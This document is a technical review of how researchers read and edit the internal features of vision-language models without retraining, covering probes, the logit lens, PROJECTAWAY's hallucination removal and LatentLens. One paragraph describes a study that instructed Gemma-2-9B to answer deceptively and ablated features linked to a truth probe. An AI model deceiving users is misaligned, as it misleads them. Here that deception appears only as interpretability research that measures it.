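# Reading and editing the internal features of vision-language models without retraining

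## How a vision-language model turns an image into features that can be read and changed

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a text fits a picture, which is useful for image search and labelling. Others write captions or answer questions about a picture. Both kinds turn the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that pass from one processing step to the next, before producing a label or a sentence. Researchers can translate some of these vectors into words, measure their associations with a person's apparent gender, and change them while the model runs, all without altering the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

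Such edits take far less compute than retraining, and an engineer can switch them off, but they are hard to make precise. A vector that represents a dog also represents much other information, so an edit that removes the dog from a caption can change other output too. To judge an edit, a reader needs to know what the researchers read, what they changed, and how the change affected both the target output and other output.

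### Two kinds of model

CLIP is the best-known model of the matching kind. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors with the same number of dimensions, in one shared space. Cosine similarity, u · v / (|u| |v|), measures how well an image and a text match. It equals 1 when their vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batch size was 32,768, so each training step included over a billion false pairings.

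To label a photograph with CLIP, a user writes the candidate labels as texts ("a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a doctor") and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Used this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train ResNet-50. Because CLIP outputs only similarities, editing the image vector can change its similarity to every possible text at once.

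Generative VLMs such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They joined CLIP's image encoder to the open language model Vicuna, using as the connector a single matrix that converts the encoder's vectors into the kind Vicuna uses for words. They trained this matrix alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the later LLaVA-1.5, which uses a small two-layer network as its connector and takes larger images, 336 pixels on a side.

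### One image on its way through LLaVA

LLaVA-1.5 cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 576 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026), arranged in a 24-by-24 grid. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and refines it over 24 layers, or stacked processing steps (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). The connector then converts each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors, producing 576 image tokens. Each token represents one patch only loosely, because the encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the picture.

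A tokenizer splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or word fragments. The model looks up the vector for each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every entry in the model's vocabulary. It then joins the image tokens and text tokens into a single sequence, usually with the image first.

The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 passes this sequence through 32 language-model layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update within a layer as two additions:

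x_mid = x + attention(x and earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The feedforward part works on each position separately, so only attention heads can move information from an image token to the words of the answer. Heads don't use later positions, so an image token that comes before the question contains no information about it.

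Each step in the model adds to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so an edit halfway through the model reaches all later layers.

At the last position, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score z for every vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: entry j gets e^z_j divided by the sum of e^z over all entries. The model picks a next token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats. (Applying the unembedding matrix to the hidden state of an image token, well before the end, gives a rough reading of that token in words; this is the logit lens.)

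Other models depart from the pattern. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three intermediate layers of its vision encoder into the first three layers of its language model (*CueClash*, 2026). Changing only the connector's output would leave the image information in those features unedited.

### Arithmetic on a hidden state

Most edits assume that a concept such as "female" corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that a state extends further along this direction the more of the concept it carries. If d is a unit vector in this direction and h is a hidden state, the dot product h · d measures how far h extends along d.

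Projecting out: h′ = h − (h · d) d

Adding: h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength

If the state is h = (3, 1) and the concept direction is d = (1, 0), then h · d = 3. Projecting out d gives (0, 1), and adding 2d gives (5, 1). Projection removes however much of the concept a state contains, so it leaves a state with none unchanged, while addition shifts every state by the same amount. Using either operation during a run to change the output is usually called steering.

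Removing one concept also changes another if their directions are not at right angles. In the same example, suppose that "female" lies along (1, 0) and "nurse" along (0.6, 0.8), because the two appeared together in the training data. The component of h = (3, 1) along "nurse" is 2.6 before the edit and 0.8 after "female" is removed, so the edit also removes most of the "nurse" component. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, which leaves more room to keep concepts separate, but their directions are still not guaranteed to be at right angles.

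Ablation and activation replacement help show which parts of a model matter. To ablate an attention head, a researcher deletes its contribution to the running sum, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and checks how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues caution that deletion can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, which makes any damage hard to interpret. Using the average disrupts the model less. Later components may also compensate for the missing head, so a small effect does not prove that the head contributed nothing.

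Activation replacement needs two runs. The researcher records hidden states while the model processes one image, copies them into the same places while it processes another, and lets the second run finish. The researcher can also copy only the part along one direction. For example, if the first coordinate is the "female" component and the first run's state is (−2, 4), replacing that component of (3, 1) in the second run gives (−2, 1).

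### Decodable, used, useful to edit

Research on internal features may claim that information can be decoded from a feature, that the model uses that information, or that changing the feature improves the output. Each claim needs a different kind of test, but papers do not always distinguish between them.

The standard tool for testing decodability is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a known property from hidden states and then tested on fresh examples. Even a probe needs a control. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) probed four VLMs for visual facts such as the colour of a marked object, and trained matching control probes on the question without the image. The control probes stayed near chance on three tasks. They did better on a task about partly hidden shapes, because the list of answer options revealed something about the answer.

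A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found that every tested aspect of a set of diagrams could be decoded from LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, and the signals persisted in the language model's image tokens, but the model still gave wrong answers. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) gave models cards with prices, weights and compatibility rules and asked for a selection that met every constraint. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it was shown alone, but when shown eight cards together, it chose a valid combination 19.75% of the time.

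Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how much performance on the model's main task drops. A later paper on the method, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), says a convincing case must show that the property is present, that performance drops without it, that the drop is larger than the one from removing an equal amount of random information, and that putting the property back restores performance. The comparison with random removal matters most, because damage of any kind tends to lower a score. Even with this comparison, the method assumes that the removal takes out the target property and nothing else, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and the nurse example above shows how a projection can break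 that assumption.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information in its image tokens by replacing their states. They made pairs of images that differ only in the fact that decides the answer, copied the image-token states from one image into the model's run on the other, and checked whether the scores moved towards the donor image's answer. As a control, they used a donor from a different pair that had the same answer as the receiving image. Matched donors shifted the scores towards their own answer more than control donors did in early and middle layers, but less consistently at the last layer tested. Some of the facts could still be decoded in late layers where matched donors no longer had an advantage, probably because attention heads had already moved the relevant information to the text positions, so the answer no longer depended on the information still in the image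 tokens.

An edit can change a model's answers without making them more accurate, as a result on a text-only model shows. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as a few active features out of thousands, and ablated different groups of them. Ablating features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The model clearly used the features in the shared group. But in a check on 800 statements, ablating them pushed the model towards answering "false" regardless of whether the statement was true. 86 answers went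 from "true" to "false" and 4 went the other way, and accuracy did not rise above its starting level of 40%.

To show that an edit improves a model, researchers have to score its outputs against correct answers before and after the edit, using examples that weren't used to design it. They should also test tasks that the edit was supposed to leave alone. Dai and colleagues used activation replacement to repair failed decisions, copying in states from a clean run. We can learn much from this about where a decision can still change, but a deployed model has no clean run to copy from.

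### What "training-free" covers

A training-free method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains no new network. Projection, addition, ablation and the logit lens are all training-free. Sparse autoencoders are not, because they are auxiliary networks that must be trained, even though the VLM itself is unchanged. Methods that depend on a trained probe don't qualify either.

Methods that avoid retraining still have requirements. The user must be able to read and overwrite hidden states, which in practice means having the weights, so these methods can't be used on a model that a company offers only through a chat window. They also need reference words or texts. To erase an object from an image, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, run the object's name through the language model and use the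 resulting hidden state as the vector to remove. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compare image tokens with words from about 3 million captions, which takes around two hours of GPU computation for each language model, though 1% of the captions worked nearly as well. Averaging or replacing hidden states requires example images, often with labels.

Jiang and colleagues edit LLaVA at layer 19 with a strength of 3.5, and InstructBLIP, another generative VLM, at layer 1 with a strength of 1.5. They chose these values for each model to maximize the effect. Choosing a layer and a strength by trial is a small amount of fitting. If researchers use the test images to make that choice, it can make a method look better than it is, as training on those images would.

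### Perceived gender and the image sets

Several of the best-studied edits concern gender. A photograph shows clothes, hair and build, but not how a person identifies. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the term "perceived gender" for an inference by an annotator or a model, which may differ from the person's own identity. Most datasets record perceived gender as one of two values, so a direction computed from these labels runs from "male" to "female" and cannot represent people who are neither.

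For *FACET* (2023), a benchmark from Meta, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues hired trained annotators to describe 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs, each person in one of 52 classes such as nurse, gardener or guitarist. The annotators could choose more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female ones, attributes outside the binary, or "cannot be determined". They marked 67% of people as male-presenting and 21% as female-presenting, and left 11% undetermined. Only 95 people fell outside the binary, too few for most statistics. Using these labels, Gustafson and colleagues found that CLIP recognised female-presenting nurses 12.9 percentage points more often than male-presenting ones, and male-presenting gardeners 16.4 points more often than female-presenting ones. FACET's terms forbid training on its annotations, so its proper use is evaluation.

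COCO is an older and more general dataset. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) presents photographs of everyday scenes, with an average of 7.7 labelled objects and five written captions per image. The whole set has 328,000 images and 91 object categories, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). Because the objects are labelled, researchers can count how many objects a model's caption mentions that aren't in the image. Some have also derived gender labels from the written captions, assuming that a writer who put "woman" saw one. Gustafson and colleagues consider such labels noisy. The labels also reflect any guesses the caption writers made about gender.

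SocialCounterfactuals uses synthetic images of people. Howard and colleagues wrote captions that combine 260 occupations with two gender terms, six races and five physical characteristics, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce matched sets of images. One set, for example, shows the same construction worker in twelve combinations of race and gender, with the background kept as constant as possible. After filtering, 170,832 image-text pairs in 13,824 sets remained. Because the images in a set are matched, a difference in a model's response within the set is unlikely to come from the background. However, the filter discarded sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes in enough of the images. The collection therefore favours people whose gender is easy for CLIP to detect, and an edit that works on them may do worse on photographs where the cues are faint.

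## Reading objects from image tokens and erasing them

Captioning models often mention objects that aren't in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. In October 2024, Jiang and colleagues proposed finding these objects in the image tokens and deleting them from those tokens while the model runs. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are now several generations old. Later studies support the view that much of the information about an object is in its own image tokens, but both the reading method and the edit have worked less well on some newer models.

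### From an image token to a word

Jiang and colleagues read image tokens with the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced for text-only models in 2020. If W is the unembedding matrix and h(l, i) is the hidden state of the image token at position i after layer l, the lens gives vocabulary entry o the probability

p(o | l, i) = softmax(W h(l, i))_o

It isn't obvious why this should work, because LLaVA learns to predict the next word only at text positions. Nothing in that training directly rewards an image token over a cat for resembling a state that produces the word "cat". Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found that it works part of the time. They took 170 COCO photographs, each with a large object, and counted how many of the tokens over the object had its name as their most probable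 word. For LLaVA-1.5, the share averaged 23.7% in the best layer for each image, which was usually well into the second half of the model. The same procedure gave 6.5% for Qwen2-VL-2B. An exact match is a strict test, because some tokens decode to a detail of the object instead. On a patterned sweater, for example, the lens returned "diam" (the start of "diamond") and "cross".

Jiang and colleagues need only one clear token. They define a model's internal confidence in an object as the highest probability that its name reaches at any image token in any layer:

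c(o) = max over l and i of p(o | l, i)

If the tokenizer splits the name into pieces, they use the most probable piece. This adds some noise, since the same piece can occur in other words. In one of their examples, LLaVA's caption for a picture of a man and a girl on a horse also mentioned a dining table. Internal confidence was 96% for "horse", 30% for "girl" and 2% for "dining table".

To test the measure, they had both models caption 5,000 COCO images and checked whether internal confidence separated the real objects in the captions from the hallucinated ones. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real object gets a higher value than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so guessing scores 0.5. Internal confidence scored 0.68 for LLaVA and 0.83 for InstructBLIP. The baseline, the probability the model gave to the object's name when writing the caption, scored only 0.47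 and 0.55. That probability was therefore almost no guide to whether the object was in the image, although the model's image tokens held some evidence of it.

The lens can also locate an object. Jiang and colleagues kept a separate value for each image token instead of taking the maximum over all of them. For LLaVA, this gives a 24-by-24 map, which they enlarged to the size of the image and thresholded to separate object from background. On a set of ImageNet pictures with known outlines, this classified 76.2% of pixels correctly. Maps made from LLaVA's attention weights reached 67.3%, and a method that uses only CLIP's image encoder reached 75.6%. LLaVA's language model thus preserves an object's location through its layers, but reading it there is barely more accurate than reading it from the encoder. The maps also depend on the word chosen. Patches that show a person often score low for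 "person", probably because they decode to something more specific, such as "skier" or "girl".

### How PROJECTAWAY edits the tokens

PROJECTAWAY, Jiang and colleagues' method for deleting an object, uses the hidden state of the object's name as the vector to remove. It takes this vector, t, at the last token of the name, where attention has already combined, say, "hot" with "dog". The method then stops the captioning run at a chosen layer and goes through every image token, including those far from any place where the object might be. For each hidden state k it computes the dot product k · t. If this is zero or negative, it leaves the state alone. If it is positive, it replaces k with

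k′ = k − α (k · t / |t|²) t

and lets the run continue. The text tokens stay as they were.

Suppose k = (3, 1) and t = (2, 0). Then k · t = 6 and |t|² = 4, so at α = 1 the method subtracts 1.5 times t, or (3, 0), and leaves (0, 1). The α = 1 case is the ordinary projection from the previous section. At α = 1.5 the method subtracts (4.5, 0) and leaves (−1.5, 1), so the component along t has changed sign.

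The edit multiplies the component along t by 1 − α, which is −0.5 at InstructBLIP's setting of 1.5 and −2.5 at LLaVA's setting of 3.5. In the example, LLaVA's setting would turn (3, 1) into (−7.5, 1), making the component along t negative and larger in magnitude than before. At these strengths, the method pushes image tokens away from the object's name, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as erasure. The positive-only condition matters because without it, a strength of 1.5 would turn (−3, 1) into (1.5, 1), adding the object to a token that had no trace of it.

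Jiang and colleagues chose the layers by trying all combinations on 500 COCO images whose captions contained at least one hallucination, and discarded any combination that removed correctly detected objects. For LLaVA, the edit at layer 19 worked best with a text vector from layer 21, and many other pairs of middle layers also worked. For InstructBLIP, the best text vector came from layer 2, and most other combinations removed correct objects too. They suggest that more pairs work for LLaVA because its makers trained the language model on images, which may have brought its image states closer to its text states, while InstructBLIP's makers kept the language model frozen. Raising α removed more hallucinations up to a point, after which the captions turned into nonsense and lost every object.

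### Removing objects when the labels are known

The main measure of success is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It picks out the object words in a caption, matches them and their synonyms to COCO's 80 labelled categories, and checks them against the objects annotated in the image. There are two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

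If four captions mention ten objects in total, and two of those objects are hallucinated, both in the same caption, CHAIR_i is 20% and CHAIR_s is 25%. CHAIR ignores anything outside the 80 categories, and a model can lower its score by mentioning fewer objects. A fair comparison therefore also needs a count of the real objects the captions still mention.

In their largest test, Jiang and colleagues used the COCO labels to identify which objects in 5,000 captions were hallucinated and which were correct. They then tried to remove objects of each kind, first one at a time and then all of an image's objects of that kind together.

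| Objects that disappeared from the caption | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Hallucinated, all together | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Correctly detected, one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Correctly detected, all together | 15.0% | 8.3% |

Removing all the hallucinated objects together lowered CHAIR_i from 15.0% to 8.9% for InstructBLIP and from 14.6% to 11.2% for LLaVA. The number of correct objects rose very slightly for both models, so the captions did not improve merely by mentioning fewer objects.

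The total number of hallucinated objects fell much less than the removal rates suggest. LLaVA's captions contained 4,372 before the edit. Removing 72.8% of them should have left about 1,200, but the edited captions contained 3,348. By this arithmetic, well over half of the remaining hallucinations were new. The same calculation for InstructBLIP, whose total went from 4,545 to 2,672, also gives more than half. When an edit stops a model from mentioning a chair, the model writes a different sentence, which may contain a new error.

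### Removing objects that the model flags itself

A deployed system has no labels, so it must detect hallucinations before it can remove them. In a separate test on 500 COCO images, Jiang and colleagues treated an object as hallucinated if its internal confidence was below 0.2 for InstructBLIP or 0.1 for LLaVA, and applied PROJECTAWAY to every such object. Some real objects also fell below the threshold, but the edit seldom removes them.

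Compared with beam search, which develops several captions in parallel and keeps the most probable one, PROJECTAWAY reduced hallucinated objects from 564 to 419 (25.7%) for InstructBLIP and from 583 to 444 (23.8%) for LLaVA. (The best pair of layers for LLaVA in the tuning experiment also gave 25.7%, but that figure relied on labels.) Simply picking the most probable word at each step produced fewer hallucinated objects than beam search, 512 and 532, and against this simpler method the reductions are about 18% and 17%. OPERA, an earlier method that changes how the model picks words, reached 472 and 462, so PROJECTAWAY produced 11% fewer hallucinated objects than OPERA for InstructBLIP and only 4% fewer for LLaVA.

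### Why visible objects survive the edit

According to Jiang and colleagues, hallucinated objects are easier to remove than correct ones because they have lower internal confidence and so leave a weaker trace in the image tokens. This is plausible, but a large component along t can't be the whole explanation, because PROJECTAWAY subtracts an amount proportional to that component and so reverses a strong one as completely as a weak one. Whatever keeps a real dog in the caption must lie in other directions, such as those for fur, a leash or a particular breed, or at positions that the edit doesn't touch.

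Attention heads may have already copied the object's identity to the text positions before the edit. This could matter in LLaVA, where the edit comes at layer 19 of 32. It is a poor explanation for InstructBLIP, where the edit comes at layer 1 and still removed only 16.2% of correct objects.

Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA stops describing an object when the image tokens over it are replaced. They used 4,318 images in which LLaVA identified a small object correctly but failed to identify it once they covered it with noise, which excluded cases where the model could guess the object from the background. They then replaced the tokens over the object with an average image token before the language model processed them. When they also replaced the immediately adjacent tokens, about 33 of the 576 in total, the object disappeared from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing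 40 random tokens removed it from 2%, and replacing the 40 tokens that a gradient-based method ranked as most important removed it from 49%. Replacing the tokens with unusually large norms, which some researchers had thought might carry a summary of the whole image, had little effect.

The 72% is not directly comparable with PROJECTAWAY's 6.9%, since the images differ and Neo and colleagues edited before the first layer. But the large difference suggests that most of the information identifying a visible object is in its tokens, but outside the single direction that represents its name.

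Neo and colleagues also blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position, where LLaVA produces its answer. On 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its original level, the largest effect of any group of layers. LLaVA therefore still uses the object's image tokens around the layer where PROJECTAWAY edits them. Blocking this attention in all layers left performance at 67% of the original, so LLaVA can also answer using information that reaches the last position through other positions.

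The same localisation appears in a newer model, InternVL-3.5. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) repeated the replacement experiment on this model and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, asking each to list the objects in an image. Replacing the object's tokens reduced InternVL's accuracy from 83.3% to 33.2%, while replacing a similar number of random tokens had almost no effect. However, InternVL receives each image twice, once as a small overview and once as detailed tiles, which complicates editing. Replacing the object's tokens in the overview alone reduced accuracy by 9.5 points, and in the tiles alone by 6.6 points, compared with 50.1 points for both. If only one copy were edited, the model would still recognise most objects from the other.

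Real objects are hard to erase, which is useful when removing hallucinations because mistaking a real object for a hallucination is mostly harmless. But it also makes the method a poor choice when a user wants the caption to omit something the photograph plainly shows.

### Detection and editing on newer models

Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1. Using internal confidence to choose the objects, they reduced CHAIR_s from 23.8% to 17.2% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% on Cambrian-1, while recall, the share of real objects that the captions mention, did not change. They picked the layers and strength from a few examples and the earlier models' settings, which suggests that the method doesn't always need an extensive search.

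An independent test had more mixed results. In *Image Tokens Matter*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied PROJECTAWAY to three models that represent an image as entries from a fixed codebook, much as they represent text as entries from a vocabulary. On the hallucination benchmark AMBER, which has its own CHAIR score, Chameleon-7B's score fell from 19.3 to 14.7. The smaller changes for Janus-Pro-7B (5.0 to 4.5) and Emu3-13B (10.3 to 9.6) could be partly due to variation between runs. All three models mentioned slightly more of the real objects after the edit. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings on part of the same benchmark, which if anything favours the method.

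Their own method, Visual Token Decontamination, uses nearly the same subtraction but removes different vectors. It finds codebook entries that are absent from the image but usually occur with those present, and subtracts their hidden states from the image tokens. This lowered the AMBER score a little further on all three models, to 13.9, 4.2 and 9.0. On Chameleon it took 188 seconds, compared with 470 for PROJECTAWAY. However, it requires training an auxiliary network once per model to group the codebook entries.

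Internal confidence itself has held up less well in later work. Lai, Lu and colleagues (*Instruction Lens Score*, 2026) tested it as a detector on five models. They used yes-or-no questions from the POPE benchmark, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and objects from captions of COCO images. The table gives the AUC of internal confidence on both, and of their own detector, InsLen, on the captions.

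| Model | Internal confidence, captions | Internal confidence, POPE | InsLen, captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

On POPE, internal confidence performs close to chance for most of the models. InsLen, which also needs no training, applies the logit lens to the tokens of the user's instruction as well. These tokens come after the image, so attention heads can combine evidence from many patches there. This helps because a single silvery patch may suggest a spoon when the object is a knife. InsLen multiplies internal confidence by the highest probability of the object's name at any instruction token, which raised the AUC on Qwen3-VL from 0.68 to 0.79. PROJECTAWAY could use this kind of detector without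 changing how it edits.

Some of the weakness comes from keeping only the maximum of what the logit lens shows. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about an object's colour, material or shape, using LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its probe, VELens, also starts from the logit lens but uses the ranks of words instead of their probabilities. For a yellow car, it computes the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow" at each token over the car, summarises these shares for each layer, and feeds the layer scores to a logistic regression. The regression needs training, but the VLM stays frozen. For colour, VELens reached an AUC of 0.97 on LLaVA and 0.94 on Qwen, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 for internal confidence. For telling an object's region from the rest of the image, VELens scored 0.90 and 0.81, compared with 0.53 and 0.58 for internal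 confidence.

Veikherman and colleagues then examined the questions that the models got wrong. Using VELens and an attention-based probe for the object, they estimated that the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. They gauged the probes' mistakes by adding noise to the object, and after allowing for these mistakes, they put the lower bounds at 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing attention from the text tokens to the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The procedure requires knowing where the object is, so it is not yet a practical fix. But the result suggests that for wrong attributes, as opposed to invented objects, getting the model to use what its image tokens contain may help more than deleting something from them.

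### Punctuation in late image tokens

On newer models, the logit lens often returns words unrelated to the patch. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, report that object maps often work poorly on Qwen2.5-VL and show several diffuse examples. Their segmentation scores support this less clearly, since the original Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.2% on the RefCOCO benchmark, above LLaVA-1.5's 59.4%. They fine-tune each model to give an object's name a high probability at patches inside its bounding box and a low probability outside. This raised the scores to 71.2% and 67.8%, respectively, but it changes the weights.

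Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, offer an explanation and a training-free remedy. They took the token vectors from a large set of captions and computed their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first few components were nearly the same for every caption dataset they tried, which suggests that they reflect general properties of text rather than any particular subject. The image tokens also had large projections onto these directions. Saini and colleagues argue that training pushes image tokens towards text so that the language model can process them, and that this shared text component hides visual detail.

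Their edit removes the first K of these directions from each image token v. If m is the average text vector and u_1 to u_K are the unit vectors of the components, then

v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · u_j) u_j

After the edit, each token has the same component along each u_j as the average text vector. This component is not zero, but it no longer differs between patches. Unlike PROJECTAWAY, the edit is the same for every image and needs no list of suspected objects.

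Before the edit, patches in layers 26 to 28 decoded to a comma, "a", "in" or "and". Afterwards, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "doorway", "deck" and "refrigerator". The published examples cover only 11 patches from four images, so they don't show how common the effect is. In *LatentLens*, Krojer and colleagues also found that the logit lens often returned punctuation, word fragments or a guess at the next word. A broader test used a linear probe for COCO's 80 object categories, which was more accurate after the edit at every layer. Projection cannot add linearly readable information to the state it edits, because a probe could already give the removed directions zero weight. The gain means that the shared component made the objects harder for the probe to detect, or that later layers processed the edited tokens differently.

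The edit also reduced hallucinations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR_i fell from 10.4% to 8.2% and CHAIR_s from 35.2% to 29.8%, while recall stayed at about 67%. Four other training-free methods lowered CHAIR_i to between 8.8% and 9.0%, but each lost 2 to 9 points of recall. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_i fell from 15.8% to 13.0%, but recall also fell from 77.9% to 75.1%, so part of the improvement may come from captions that mention fewer objects. Both models scored slightly higher on two general benchmarks, MME and MMBench.

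Saini and colleagues also tested whether the shared component makes the model more likely to guess that an image contains objects that usually appear with the ones it shows. They chose images that contained a dining table but none of the objects usually found with one, such as a person, a cup or a bottle. The unedited model often mentioned the missing objects anyway, and the edit cut these hallucinations by more than half on average. This result fits their explanation, but it doesn't establish that the effect is specific to the text component. Their two ablations vary the number of components and the layer of the edit, and neither compares the text components with other directions along which image tokens vary just as much.

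## Describing image tokens with words in context

Saini and colleagues edited late image tokens to get more readable words out of them. In *LatentLens*, Krojer and colleagues compared unedited tokens with vectors for words in captions instead of isolated vocabulary entries. In 13 of the 15 models they tested, more than half of the image tokens then had a word related to the picture among their nearest neighbours, often from the language model's input onwards. Such tokens had seemed rare in early layers under the logit lens. This is good evidence that the choice of lens can change the conclusion, but it doesn't show what a model does with its image tokens.

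### Three lenses as one procedure

The simplest lens, EmbeddingLens, compares an image token with the word vectors in the embedding matrix. This is a natural first choice because the connector has to produce vectors that fit into the same sequence as the word vectors. But an embedding has no context. "Stories" has the same embedding in a sentence about a building as in one about a book, and the model needs several layers to combine it with the words around it. The vision encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the picture into each image token, so the token may be more similar to a word's vector after those layers than to the word's embedding.

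The logit lens may fail in a different way, by predicting the next word. On a patch containing the printed word "couch", it returned "potato". Both lenses are also limited to the model's vocabulary, which contains many word fragments.

Krojer and colleagues describe all three lenses as the same procedure, which scores a hidden state against a set of reference vectors, keeps the few with the highest scores, and returns the text attached to them.

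| Lens | Reference vectors | Score | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Embedding matrix | Cosine similarity | Vocabulary entries |
| Logit lens | Unembedding matrix | Dot product | Vocabulary entries |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of caption words at several layers | Cosine similarity | Words with their captions |

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which matters here because image tokens are often 10 to 100 times longer than text tokens. An image token of (30, 10) and a text state of (3, 1) have a similarity of 1.

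### Building the index

The captions come from Visual Genome, a dataset of short descriptions of regions in photographs. Krojer and colleagues run 2.99 million of them through the language model and store the hidden states of their words at eight layers, from layer 1 to near the end. They keep at most 20 states per vocabulary entry at each layer, chosen at random. To read an image token, they compute its cosine similarity with the stored states from all eight layers and return the five closest. An image token at the input can therefore match a caption word at layer 8 or 16.

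In the paper's illustration, a patch of a clock tower matches the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The stored state for "clocks" can contain information about the words before it, such as "stone tower" and "gold", but not about any words after it. If the match is only a piece of a word, such as "elf" in "b", "elf" and "ry", the method uses the caption to return the whole word, "belfry".

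To check whether the captions help, Krojer and colleagues looked at 50 tokens that already had a relevant word. The words before the match improved the description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

An index for one language model takes about 13 hours to build, including two hours of GPU computation, and occupies 26 GB. A search takes 29 milliseconds per image. Keeping a random 1% of the stored states reduces the index to 250 MB. In a test on three models, 71.6% of image tokens were interpretable with the full index, 67.3% with 1% of the states, and 58.4% with 0.1%. A small index can still find a related word for most patches, but the descriptions become less precise.

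### How many image tokens have a readable description

Krojer and colleagues built nine of their 15 models by pairing each of three language models with each of three vision encoders. They trained only the connector, using detailed captions. Any resemblance between image tokens and text therefore had to come from the connector or already exist between the two frozen networks. The other six models were existing VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

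For each model, they sampled 100 patches from 100 images and read their tokens at several layers. GPT-5 then judged the five words for each token. It was given the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, plus a close-up of the box. It could label a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (a related idea) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A token counted as interpretable if at least one of its five words received any of these labels. They withheld the captions from GPT-5 because, in trials, including them led to far-fetched connections.

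To validate the judge, Krojer and colleagues annotated 1,020 cases themselves, covering all three lenses. The judge agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of them. Cohen's κ corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 51% of cases. The judge is therefore reliable enough to detect large differences between lenses, but not small ones.

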